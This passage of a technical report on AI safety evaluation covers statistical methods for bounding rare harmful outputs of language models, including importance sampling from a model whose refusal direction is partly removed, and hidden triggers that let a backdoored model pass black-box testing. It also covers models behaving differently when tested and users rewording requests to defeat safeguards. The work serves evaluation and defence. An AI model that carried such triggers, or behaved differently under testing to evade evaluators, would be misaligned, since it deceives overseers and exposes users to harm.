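These calculations assume that the evaluator fixed the number of trials in advance. Suppose she planned 2,995 trials for a limit of 0.1%, saw one failure, and decided to continue to 4,742, where one failure would be acceptable. Either plan alone would pass a system exactly at the limit 5% of the time, but switching plans after a failure gives the system a second chance and raises that to 7.6%. A third chance, at about 6,300 trials with two failures allowed, would raise it to about 9%. If she could keep adding trials indefinitely, the system would eventually pass.

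Statisticians call this optional stopping and have developed methods that allow it. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains these methods with the example of a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis. The game is fair if the hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence against it.

For a limit p₀ of 0.1%, the evaluator might bet that the true rate is p₁ = 0.01%. She starts with a stake of 1. After each clean trial, she multiplies it by

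(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) = 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009,

and after each failure she multiplies it by p₁/p₀ = 0.1. If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, the average multiplier is 0.999 × (0.9999/0.999) + 0.001 × 0.1 = 1, so the game is fair. At higher rates she loses on average. A result called Ville's inequality implies that a gambler in a fair game who never goes into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying her stake by 20. The evaluator can therefore check the total after every trial and accept the claim as soon as it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing a system at or above the limit.

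*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) sets out the general theory, in which such a running total is an example of an e-process. *CELEUS* (2026) applies e-processes to language model evaluation, choosing informative samples and stopping once the estimate is precise enough. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses the same theory to test whether a system has any failure modes, and lets auditors choose each sample based on what they have already found. That suits expert attackers, but finding out whether a failure mode exists is a different task from bounding the failure rate for ordinary users.

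In the example above, flexibility modestly increases the number of trials needed. A clean run reaches a total of 20 after 3,327 trials instead of 2,995, and each failure raises the number of clean trials needed by about 2,560.

Sequential tests can also save trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which keeps the same kind of running total but also stops with an unfavourable verdict if the total falls too low. They report that it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed test when the capability is truly absent. That saving must be relative to longer fixed tests that tolerate some failures. It can't be relative to the shortest clean run, because any rule that accepted a limit of 0.1% after fewer than 2,995 clean trials would pass a system with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% more than 5% of the time. In the example, stopping after 3,327 clean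 trials saves 30% compared with the fixed test of 4,742 trials that allows one failure.

Not every method that permits early stopping is suitable for rare failures. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, samples responses to one prompt and uses an upper bound intended to hold at every sample size at once. It adds to the observed failure rate the quantity

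√( ln(2·log₂(2n)/δ) / 2n ),

where 1 − δ is the confidence level. After 3,000 clean responses at 95% confidence, this gives about 3.2%, compared with 0.1% from the rule of three. After 3 million it gives 0.11%, about a thousand times the rule-of-three figure, because the bound shrinks only with the square root of n. It may be adequate for controlling common errors in answers to factual questions, but it is nearly useless for a one-in-a-million limit.

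### Testing many capabilities

A developer usually tests for many dangerous capabilities, and each extra test is another chance for the system to pass by luck. Suppose a system is exactly at the limit for each of 20 capabilities, and the evaluator runs an independent test with a 5% error rate for each. The chance that she wrongly clears the system on at least one capability is 64%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Each of the 20 tests then has an error rate of 0.25%, and the zero-failure bound rises from 3/n to 6/n. Keeping the original bound requires only twice as many trials per capability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a correction based on a method by the statistician R. J. Simes. It ranks the results from strongest to weakest and applies a less strict standard to the lower-ranked ones, but its guarantee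 depends on how the tests are related.

The developer doesn't need a correction if the claim is that all 20 capabilities are below their limits and the evaluator accepts it only if every test passes. If that claim is false, at least one capability is at or above its limit. That capability has at most a 5% chance of passing its test, so the evaluator has at most a 5% chance of accepting the claim. The developer does need a correction if it will report whichever capabilities pass.

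*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) applies a correction to kinds of failure that nobody had listed beforehand. The study uses about 700,000 samples to try to rule out new failure types with a frequency above 0.00286%. A type exactly that common would appear about 20 times on average, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Allowing for up to ten new types raises the total error rate to 5%. The conclusion also assumes that there are no more than ten such types and that the search finds every type that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

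### Imperfect judges

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for harms in any study that recorded none. For a language model, the answer depends largely on how well the judge detects failures.

If the model fails with probability p and the judge catches 80% of failures, each trial produces a detected failure with probability 0.8p. When the judge flags nothing in n trials, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/n on 0.8p, so the bound on p is 3.75/n. For 3,000 trials, that is 0.125%, compared with 0.1% if the judge caught every failure.

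The 80% is an estimate, based for example on a check in which the judge caught 40 of 50 known failures. To keep 95% confidence overall, the evaluator can allow a 2.5% chance of error each for the judge and the system. The lower bound on the judge's detection rate is then about 66%, the upper bound on the rate of detected failures is about 3.7/n, and the upper bound on p is about 5.6/n. This combined bound is cautious because it assumes bad luck in both tests at once.

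A larger worry is that the 50 known failures may be unlike the ones the system produces. A judge that detects openly dangerous instructions may miss the same instructions in code or spread over several replies. If the system fails mainly in ways the judge misses, the real detection rate could be close to zero, and neither 3.75/n nor 5.6/n would be a valid upper bound.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for a model judge's missed failures and false alarms when testing whether a failure rate is below a limit. They use a small set of responses labelled by humans and a much larger set labelled by the judge. From the small set, they estimate the judge's detection rate t and false-alarm rate f. They then replace the limit p₀ with t·p₀ + f·(1 − p₀), the share of responses the judge would flag if the system's failure rate were exactly p₀, as in Chouldechova and colleagues'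 formula. Finally, they lower this threshold to allow for sampling error, including error in the estimates of t and f.

In experiments with small models on toxic comments, hate speech and harmful answers, Feng and colleagues' method kept the rate of wrongful passes close to the intended 5%. It detected acceptable systems more often than a test using the human labels alone when the judge was good, but could do worse when the judge was poor. It always had less power than an ideal version with known values of t and f, a shortfall they call the oracle gap.

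Their simulated examples use a limit of 25%, and the method becomes much harder to use when failures are rare. Suppose the limit is 0.1%, t is 80%, and the evaluator estimates f to be 1% from 1,000 harmless responses. After adjustment, the limit is about 1.08% of responses flagged, but the uncertainty in f alone lowers the passing mark to about 0.56%. The judge would still flag about 1% of responses from a system that never fails, so that system would almost never pass, however many responses the judge labelled. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method's approximations may be imprecise for rare failures.

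One practical solution is to have humans review every flagged response, as Moshood and colleagues did. If the reviewers are accurate, false alarms take up their time but do not inflate the failure count. If they confirm no failures, the evaluator only has to correct for any the judge missed. However, 3 million trials with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 30,000 responses to review.

### Related prompts

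Evaluators often produce large test sets by filling in templates, for example by inserting 30 different chemicals into one question. Responses to prompts from the same template may tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, every template either always produces a failure or never does, so an evaluator who makes 3,000 prompts from 100 templates has only 100 independent trials. Her upper bound on the failure rate after a run without failures is then about 3% instead of 0.1%.

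The 3% bound does not require such strong dependence, which may be unrealistic. If she drew the templates independently from a population of templates, the probability that one template produces no failures is at most 1 − p, however its 30 prompts are related. The probability of no failures in the whole test is therefore at most (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. If the judge catches only 80% of failures, the bound rises to about 3.7%.

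An evaluator who wants a tighter bound has to assume something about the dependence. A common approximation, which Kaur recommends as a first check, divides the number of prompts by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)·ρ,

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ measures how strongly their outcomes are correlated. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.9, so 3,000 prompts are worth about 770 independent ones. Applying the rule of three to that number gives a bound of 0.39%.

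Kaur cautions against putting an effective sample size into an exact formula, because it is not a real count of trials. It is better to model the failure rate as varying between templates. One such model, the beta-binomial, gives a bound of about 0.22% with the same ρ. The difference between 0.22% and 0.39% comes entirely from the method of calculation.

A run without failures contains almost no information about ρ, because estimating it requires seeing whether failures cluster within templates. The evaluator could take a value from tests of an earlier version of the system or of a less serious harm, but failures there might cluster differently. NIST found that well-specified models that account for the difficulty of each question estimate uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods, but they rely on more assumptions about the data, which an evaluator has little chance of checking without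 failures. The safest choice is to report the 3% bound and, if possible, write more templates, since adding another 30 prompts to each existing template would leave that bound unchanged.

### Fixing a failure and starting again

When a test reveals a failure, developers usually try to fix it. They might then rerun the test on the repaired system and, if it passes, report only that run.

In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) studied a case involving the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The operator wanted to show with 99% confidence that the software would fail on no more than one demand in a thousand, which requires 4,603 simulated demands without a failure. One proposal was to fix the fault after any failure and repeat the test at its original length. This seemed cautious because it did not count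 the demands the software had handled correctly before the failure.

Littlewood and Wright objected that the proposal also disregarded earlier failures. An early failure suggests that the software may be poorly made, and if testers keep repeating the test, a system will eventually pass by luck, even if nobody fixes anything. The problem is greater with a 95% standard. A system with a failure rate exactly at a limit of 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure, so it will more likely than not pass at least once in 14 attempts. Repeating a test 14 times is costly with a reactor simulator, but it may be easy with a language model and an automatic judge.

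They proposed counting all the demands and failures so far. Starting from a neutral prior, the repaired software would need 5,635 further clean demands if the failure came on the 1,000th demand, but only 2,033 if it came on the 4,602nd, at the very end of the first test. (The prior makes the original requirement 4,602 instead of 4,603.)

Littlewood and Wright were dissatisfied that a late failure could lead to an easier second test, so they preferred to state the requirement as a high probability of no failures over a given number of future demands. Under one such requirement with the same initial test length, even a failure on the final demand would make the next test slightly longer than the first, at 4,627 demands.

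Both rules assume that a repair leaves the failure rate unchanged. This is pessimistic if the repair works, but Littlewood and Wright point out that a repair can also introduce a worse fault. The assumption is especially doubtful for language models, because retraining a model to refuse one request may change its responses to many others.

The evaluator can avoid assuming anything about the repair by treating each version as a new system and making each test stricter than the last. For example, she could allow a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing the first version, 1.25% for the second, and keep halving it. The chance of ever passing a version whose failure rate is at or above the limit would then be at most 5%. For a limit of 0.1%, the first version would need 3,688 trials without a failure, the second 4,380 and the third 5,073.

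Each version also needs new test prompts. If the developer fixed the system using the prompts that exposed the failure, success on those prompts shows that the fix worked on them, but they are no longer a random sample of what users might ask.

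## Estimating failures too rare to observe directly

A system that fails on one relevant request in a million will pass a test of 10,000 such requests without a failure about 99% of the time. If users send it a million relevant requests a day, it will fail once a day on average. The evaluator could run a longer test, but supporting the nerve-agent claim already takes about 3 million trials without a failure, and a limit ten times stricter would take about 30 million.

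Counting failures uses very little of the information in each trial. A refusal looks the same whether the model had a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-billion chance of complying. But a language model computes a probability for every token it might produce, and an evaluator who can read those probabilities can often tell the two cases apart. Researchers have used these probabilities to estimate risks far smaller than one over the number of trials.

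### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare event by sampling from a process in which the event is common, then weighting the results to correct for the difference. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies it to query-level risk, q(x), by sampling from a deliberately less safe version of the model.

Write P(y) for the probability that the original model gives response y to the request, and U(y) for the probability that the less safe version does. Let h(y) be 1 if the judge counts y as a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

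q(x) = Σ P(y)·h(y) = Σ U(y)·[P(y)/U(y)]·h(y).

The last sum is an average over responses from the less safe version, so the evaluator draws k responses from that version, gives each failure a weight of P(y)/U(y) and each harmless response a weight of zero, and divides the total by k. She can calculate both probabilities exactly by multiplying token probabilities. The estimate is right on average as long as the less safe version can produce every response that the original can.

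Suppose the original model gives harmful help once in 10,000 samples and the less safe version gives it half the time. If every harmful response is 5,000 times as probable under the less safe version, each harmful response has a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. About 250 of 500 samples from the less safe version will be harmful, so the estimate will be close to 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, with a typical relative error of under 5%. Drawing the 500 samples from the original model instead would give only about a 5% chance of seeing any harmful response.

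In practice the weights vary, which can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose half of the original model's risk comes from harmful help disguised as fiction. The less safe version answers bluntly and writes such fiction only once in 10,000 samples, so each fictional example has a weight of 0.5. About 95% of the time, 500 samples will include no fiction, and the estimate will be about half the true risk. If one fictional example appears, the estimate will be about ten times too high. The method is still right on average, but an evaluator who runs it once will probably get an answer that is too low and won't be able to tell from her samples.

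Long responses make this worse, because the weight is the product of the probability ratios for every token. If each token were 5% more probable under one model than under the other, the ratio for a 200-token response would be more than 17,000.

The best substitute would produce only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the original model produces them. Every weight would then equal q(x), and a single sample would give the exact answer. Nobody can build such a model without already knowing the answer, so the researchers looked for an approximation. They averaged the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) over 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with refusing, and partly removing the component along that direction from the activations makes the model refuse less often.

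They then brought the altered model closer to the original by blending the two models' token probabilities and by having the altered model generate only the opening of each response and the original generate the rest. After the switch, every ratio is 1, so the later tokens don't affect the weight. The researchers used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings that should give the least variable estimates.

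The researchers used the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, without jailbreaks, and a small model trained for the task judged the responses. They compared the results with the 10,000 direct samples per request described earlier. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response.

| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
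| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With this many samples, even a very accurate judge could produce misleading figures. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to produce harmful help even if none ever did. The result for Olmo-3-7B implies a false-alarm rate of at most about one in 50,000 on that model's responses, but the rate could be higher for models that phrase their refusals differently.

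Importance sampling generally matched the direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate risks of around one in 10,000. The researchers also used it to measure how often two of the models flattered users or invented facts when asked leading but harmless questions. The method was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest when the behaviour was rarest.

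That agreement validates the method only for risks that 10,000 direct samples can measure. The comparison left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful response, and those are the ones where an evaluator most needs another method. Some estimates are far below that range, including one of 5 in a trillion. Such a figure could easily be much too low, for the reason the fiction example illustrates.

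### Other wordings and other requests

The estimate of 5 in a trillion was for Phi-4's response to one wording of the request. The researchers asked another model, Grok-3, to reword the request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. The riskiest rewording had an estimated risk of 0.15%, about 300 million times higher. They did the same for 309 of the 313 requests (Grok-3 refused the other four) and found that ordinary rewording could shift the risk by several orders of magnitude.

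Picking the highest of 25 estimates favours those that are too high by luck, so the researchers checked the result with new samples from the original models. For a subset of 100 requests, they sampled 100 responses to each wording. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the riskiest rewordings, compared with 5% and 31% for Phi-4.

A claim about an average failure rate therefore requires averaging q(x) over many inputs. Importance sampling reduces the error from sampling responses, but not the error from choosing inputs. If one request in 10,000 has a 10% chance of producing a failure and the rest have no risk, the failure rate is one in 100,000, ten times the limit in the nerve-agent claim. An evaluator who perfectly measured the risk of 1,000 random requests would still miss every risky request about 90% of the time and estimate a failure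 rate of zero.

*Estimating Tail Risks* also uses query-level risks to predict how risky the worst of n new requests will be. Let F(τ) be the share of tested requests with a risk of at most τ. If the new requests come independently from the same population, the probability that at least one has a risk above τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

The researchers split the 7,725 rewordings at random, and the 30% they used for evaluation gave accurate predictions for the rest. This was a fairly easy test, because nearly every new wording closely resembled some in the evaluation set and there were only about 2.3 times as many new wordings as old ones. The formula also gives a probability of zero for any risk higher than the highest in the evaluation set. A developer who wants to predict what will happen with a thousand times as many requests has to extrapolate.

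### Forecasting the riskiest request

Jones and colleagues had already proposed a way to do this. They give each evaluation request a score

ψ = −log(−log q(x)),

which rises with the risk. Using natural logarithms, a risk of one in a million has a score of about −2.6, one in a thousand about −1.9, and one in two about 0.4. On this scale, differences between very small risks remain visible.

The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the largest of a great many draws follows one of three patterns. If the scores follow the one called the Gumbel distribution, then for high scores the share S(ψ) of requests that score above ψ satisfies

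log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. Jones and colleagues justify this choice partly by analogy with the way language models improve predictably as developers use more computing power to train them. That is a reason to try a straight line, not a proof that the scores will follow one.

An evaluator with 1,000 scored requests takes the ten highest scores. She assumes that about one request in 1,000 would score above the highest of them, two in 1,000 above the next, and so on down to ten in 1,000. She then fits a straight line to the logarithms of these shares. To forecast the riskiest of n requests, she finds the score at which the line reaches a share of 1/n:

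ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Finally, she converts this score back to a probability.

For example, suppose the line puts the risk above 10⁻¹² for one request in 100 and above 10⁻⁹ for one in 1,000. Because the line is straight on this scale, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here 0.75. Without having seen any failures, the evaluator can therefore forecast a risk of 10⁻⁶·⁷⁵ for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and 10⁻⁵·⁰⁶, or about nine in a million, for the riskiest of 100,000.

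Jones and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 model-written requests about each of 19 chemical and biological hazards. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest query-level risk among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

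The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 evaluation requests to about 1.3 with 1,000. But a developer who treated these forecasts as upper limits would have been wrong about a third of the time, whereas a 95% upper confidence bound is wrong at most 5% of the time.

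To save computing time, Jones and colleagues also limited most of these tests to the probability of one fixed sentence that contained a key fact. This leaves out every other way of conveying the fact, so it is not the probability of harmful help in general. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled each request 100 or more times and looked for a keyword anywhere in the response. The forecasts were then off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but these risks were large enough to measure by repeated sampling, which leaves less room for large errors.

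Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a way to measure the risk of any harmful response with less compute, and *Estimating Tail Risks* has since shown that this works for small open models. However, it did not extrapolate from a fitted line, so it doesn't show how accurate such extrapolation would be with these better measurements.

Other later work has been less encouraging. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to eleven models, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, using real user prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations. They defined the risk as the probability that the model's response begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models, in one example by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

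Their analysis identifies several sources of error. Chance variation in the highest evaluation scores usually makes the forecast too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. The true curve may also bend away from the line in either direction. The most dangerous error occurs when users send a rare kind of request that the evaluation set lacks. If such requests make up a share ε of the population, the probability that m evaluation requests include none of them but n deployment requests include at least one is

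(1 − ε)ᵐ·(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ).

If one in 10,000 requests is of the rare kind, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 evaluation requests include none of them and 100,000 deployment requests include at least one. Fitting a different curve to the evaluation scores would not help, because scores from common requests may contain no information about the rare kind.

A developer can't simply add a safety margin, because the size and direction of the error depend on what she measures. When Schwarzer and Niekum tried other scores on the same conversations, such as response length or a toxicity rating, the forecasts were usually too high. They think this is because those scores have a ceiling and the forecast line continues past it.

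Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself to make the forecast accurate. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a small model had to keep a password secret. A gentler version of the training reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. A developer who did this would have a new system to test, and the training might lower the scores without making the system safer. The score in the password game covered only the first token of the reply, so a model could have learned to reveal the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked thousands of longer replies from one trained model and found no leaks.

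### Rare outputs over a population of inputs

An earlier approach estimates the failure rate over a whole population of inputs without measuring the risk of each one. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied three tiny models with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random strings of tokens, such as fragments of Python code, and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction for the next token. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured these with about 4.3 billion random inputs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

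The most accurate methods used importance sampling on the inputs, favouring tokens that made the target output more likely and weighting the results accordingly. But these methods have to find at least one input that triggers the output, or the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried extrapolating from the model's activations. They split each activation into two uncorrelated parts, treated the parts as independent, and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Extrapolation was less accurate than importance sampling but could give a useful estimate without an example of the failure.

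Wu and Hilton argue that such methods are worth developing because some failures may be practically impossible to find by searching. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody could feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate because the codes behave as if random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling on inputs often returned zero for the rarest outputs, while recombining activations tended to give estimates that were too high. They developed a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-million event might become six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the step before. Their method was usually more accurate when they penalized overestimates and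 underestimates about equally. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, recombining activations could score better because it tended to overestimate.

A developer making a safety claim has good reason to prefer overestimating the probability of failure to underestimating it. But a method that usually overestimated the probability of single tokens in tiny models may not overestimate the probability that a large model gives harmful help, so its estimates are not upper bounds.

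### Guaranteed lower bounds

Nazeri and colleagues search a tree in which each branch is a possible next token, and add up the probabilities of the harmful responses they find. The sum is a lower bound on the prompt's query-level risk and has no sampling error.

The complete tree is far too large to explore. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and responses of up to 128 tokens, it has about 10⁶⁴⁰ complete paths. But a partial sum still gives a lower bound, so any guess about where the harmful responses are can guide the search. Nazeri and colleagues favour branches that are fairly probable and whose activations are close to a direction associated with harmful answers. A poor guess makes the bound lower, but the bound is still valid.

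To save effort, the researchers stop following a branch once its text is harmful and add the probability of all its possible continuations to the harmful total. This is valid only if nothing the model adds later could make the response harmless. Most of their experiments meet this condition because the judge looks for words on a list, and later text cannot remove a word that has already appeared. A human judge might change her verdict if the rest of the response showed that the information was wrong.

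One experiment compared direct sampling with a tree search on a request to a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive. Each method was allowed about 1,000 generated tokens. At a temperature of 1.0, direct sampling found no harmful responses, which gave a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0 to 5.2% for their probability. The tree search found harmful responses with a total probability of about 4 in 10 million. For a similar request to Phi-4, the total was about 2 in 100 trillion.

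If the developer had claimed that no request has a risk above one in 10 million, the result for Llama would refute the claim without the need for a confidence level. If the claimed limit had been one in a million, the result would not support the claim, because the true risk could be 4 in 10 million or 4%. More searching can raise the lower bound but cannot rule out a higher risk. Ranking models by their lower bounds would also be a mistake, because an ineffective search can produce a very low bound for a dangerous model.

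To support a safety claim, an evaluator needs an upper bound on the probability of a harmful response. She could get one by adding up the probabilities of responses she knows to be harmless and subtracting the total from 1. For a bound of one in a million, those responses would need a total probability of at least 99.9999%, which seems infeasible for answers much longer than one line.

### Judges, access and inputs

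The tree search removes sampling error, but not errors by the judge. A judge that looks for listed words will count a response as harmful even if it names an ingredient only in a warning, and the "guaranteed" bound will include that error.

Importance sampling can magnify the judge's mistakes. In the earlier example, the original model refuses almost every time and the less safe version refuses half the time, so a typical refusal has a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among 500 samples, that mistake adds 2/500, or 0.4 percentage points, to an estimate that should be 0.01%. If people can't review every flagged response, they should start with those with the largest weights.

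Most of these methods also need access that outsiders rarely have. *Estimating Tail Risks* and Nazeri and colleagues use the model's internal activations, and Jones and colleagues use its output probabilities for most of their tests. A developer has both for its own model, but an independent evaluator of a closed model may only be able to send requests and read responses.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only the model's responses to prompts. They generate prompts from random numbers, keep those that produce the most extreme responses, generate similar prompts that do at least as well, and repeat. As with Parulekar and Liu's method, the probability of the final event is the product of the probabilities of the steps. They tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 this way, sometimes with as few as 200 queries.

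But the behaviour they measured in those two models was writing extremely long responses. Length increases gradually, so each round can build on the last. Harmful help would be harder to reach this way if the model refused most prompts equally firmly. The prompts were also strings of tokens from a mathematical formula, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading their probabilities as estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

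Even with full access, an evaluator must account for the rest of the system. If a filter blocks some responses, she should count a harmful response as a failure only when the filter would let it through. Conversations are harder to evaluate because the user's next message depends on the model's last reply. *Estimating Tail Risks* gives a formula that multiplies the weights across turns, but the formula requires a realistic simulation of the user. The paper's experiments covered only single requests to models that do not reason before answering.

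Estimates and forecasts for a population of requests apply to real use only if the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs users will send. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and suggest drawing test inputs from past usage or a small trial release, but they note that attackers may change their requests in response to the model. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even a small mismatch can matter. Two distributions of risk scores can be almost identical by standard measures, yet for a large enough deployment their forecasts of the highest score should differ by an arbitrarily large amount.

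## When the test differs from real use

Suppose an evaluator runs 3 million relevant conversations without a failure, but 0.1% of conversations after release are of a kind her sample never included. If the system fails on all of those, its failure rate in use is one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the limit in the nerve-agent claim. Her calculation is still correct, but only for the kinds of conversation she sampled.

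The inputs in a test can differ from those in real use because users' interests change or because some users deliberately look for failures. The model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

### Triggers that are rare in testing

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies a model that behaves unsafely on a set of inputs, called the trigger, and exactly like a safe model on all others. The trigger appears at a rate of at most ε in testing and at least δ in use, where δ is larger than ε. A trigger can exist without anyone having planted it. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose developer rarely tested it in snow but whose owner lives where it snows all the time. For a chatbot, the trigger could be a topic that became popular only after release.

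Let L be the difference between the failure rates on trigger inputs and on other inputs. A passive evaluator draws m test inputs at random and uses the results to estimate the failure rate in use. Srivastava proves that, whatever method she uses, there is a model for which her average error is at least

(δL/4)·(1 − ε)ᵐ.

The proof compares a safe model with one that differs from it only on the trigger, so that their failure rates in use differ by at least δL. With probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ, no test input hits the trigger. The evaluator then sees the same responses whichever model she has, and has to give the same estimate for both. Her errors for the two models add up to at least δL, so they average at least half of that. (Srivastava's formula has a quarter instead of a half because the proof first turns the estimate into a yes-or-no decision, which loses a factor of two.)

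For example, let ε be one in a million and m be 100,000. The chance that the test meets the trigger at all is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

Suppose the trigger makes up 1% of real requests and the unsafe model always fails on it. That model will probably pass the test without a failure, and the rule of three will give an upper bound of 0.003% on its failure rate, when its true rate in use is 1%, more than 300 times as high. The clean result is also only about 1.1 times as probable for the safe model as for the unsafe one, so it is very weak evidence of safety. The evaluator would need about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of meeting the trigger, and in practice she would not know ε.

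She might hope to do better by choosing each input in light of the earlier responses. Srivastava shows that this doesn't help in the worst case. Imagine that a random rule places each possible input in the trigger with probability ε, in such a way that responses to earlier inputs give no clue about the next one. However cleverly she chooses, m queries hit the trigger with probability at most mε, and her average error for some model is at least

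(εL/4)·(1 − mε).

This formula starts with ε instead of δ because a randomly scattered trigger is on average as rare in use as in testing. With the same numbers as before, the guaranteed error is only about 0.2 in a million.

A trigger can escape an adaptive search and still be common in use only if somebody knows where it is. Srivastava constructs such a case with cryptography. The model misbehaves only when two parts of the input match according to a secret function. People with the key can produce matching inputs whenever they like, while an evaluator without it would have to guess. The construction relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and it fails if the evaluator can compute the function. Like the hidden block of failing inputs in the proof by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, it describes sabotage better than it describes an ordinary change in what users ask.

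Srivastava also considers an evaluator who can read the model's internals. She applies a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as its input, to judge whether the trigger is active. Suppose the probe detects a share α₁ of trigger inputs and correctly clears a share α₀ of the others. With γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1 as a measure of its quality, a sample of

18·ln(12/η)/(γ²·e²)

inputs from real use, and as many from the test population, is enough to estimate the failure rate in use to within e, with a probability of error of at most η. For a probe with a quality of 0.8, a margin of one percentage point and a 5% chance of error, that comes to about 1.5 million inputs from each.

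The sample size doesn't depend on how rare the trigger is in testing, but the evaluator needs inputs from real use, which she normally lacks before release. If she had about 18,000 of them, she could get the same accuracy by running the model on them and judging the responses directly. A probe would be much more valuable if it could reveal an unknown trigger before release, but the theorem does not show that any probe can.

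As Srivastava acknowledges, these worst-case results show that some conceivable models would defeat a test, not that real models have such triggers. The proofs for passive and adaptive testing also assume that the unsafe model gives no hint of its trigger on any other input. A real model that gave dangerous answers about one topic might well give suspicious answers about related topics, and an evaluator who noticed them could investigate.

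An evaluator can also make a claim that holds under some changes in use. If she divides requests into 20 known kinds and sees no failures in 3,000 trials of each, she can say with 95% confidence, after a Bonferroni correction, that no kind has a failure rate above 0.2%. This limit applies to any mixture of the 20 kinds, so it still holds if one kind becomes more common. It does not cover new kinds of request or changes in what people ask within one kind.

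### Users who search for failures

A person who wants harmful help rewords requests that the system refused, keeps whatever seemed to work, and stops when she succeeds. Her attempts are neither random nor independent, and other users may copy them, so a system might refuse every attempt in its first month and only half in its second. No single failure rate describes both months, so the rule of three, which assumes independent trials, would be misleading here.

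It makes more sense to measure how much searching people need to do before they find a way around the safeguards. Suppose searchers find one at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that T hours of searching produce nothing is

e^(−λT).

Setting this equal to 5% gives λ = 3/T, which is the rule of three with hours in place of trials. If experts search for 3,000 hours without success, the upper bound is about one discovery per 1,000 hours.

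An upper bound of one discovery per 1,000 hours would still allow an average of ten discoveries if attackers spent 10,000 hours on the system after release. To show that attackers have at most a 1% chance of making even one discovery in that time, the developer would need a bound of about one per million hours. That would take 3 million hours of searching without a discovery, or about 1,500 years of full-time work by one person.

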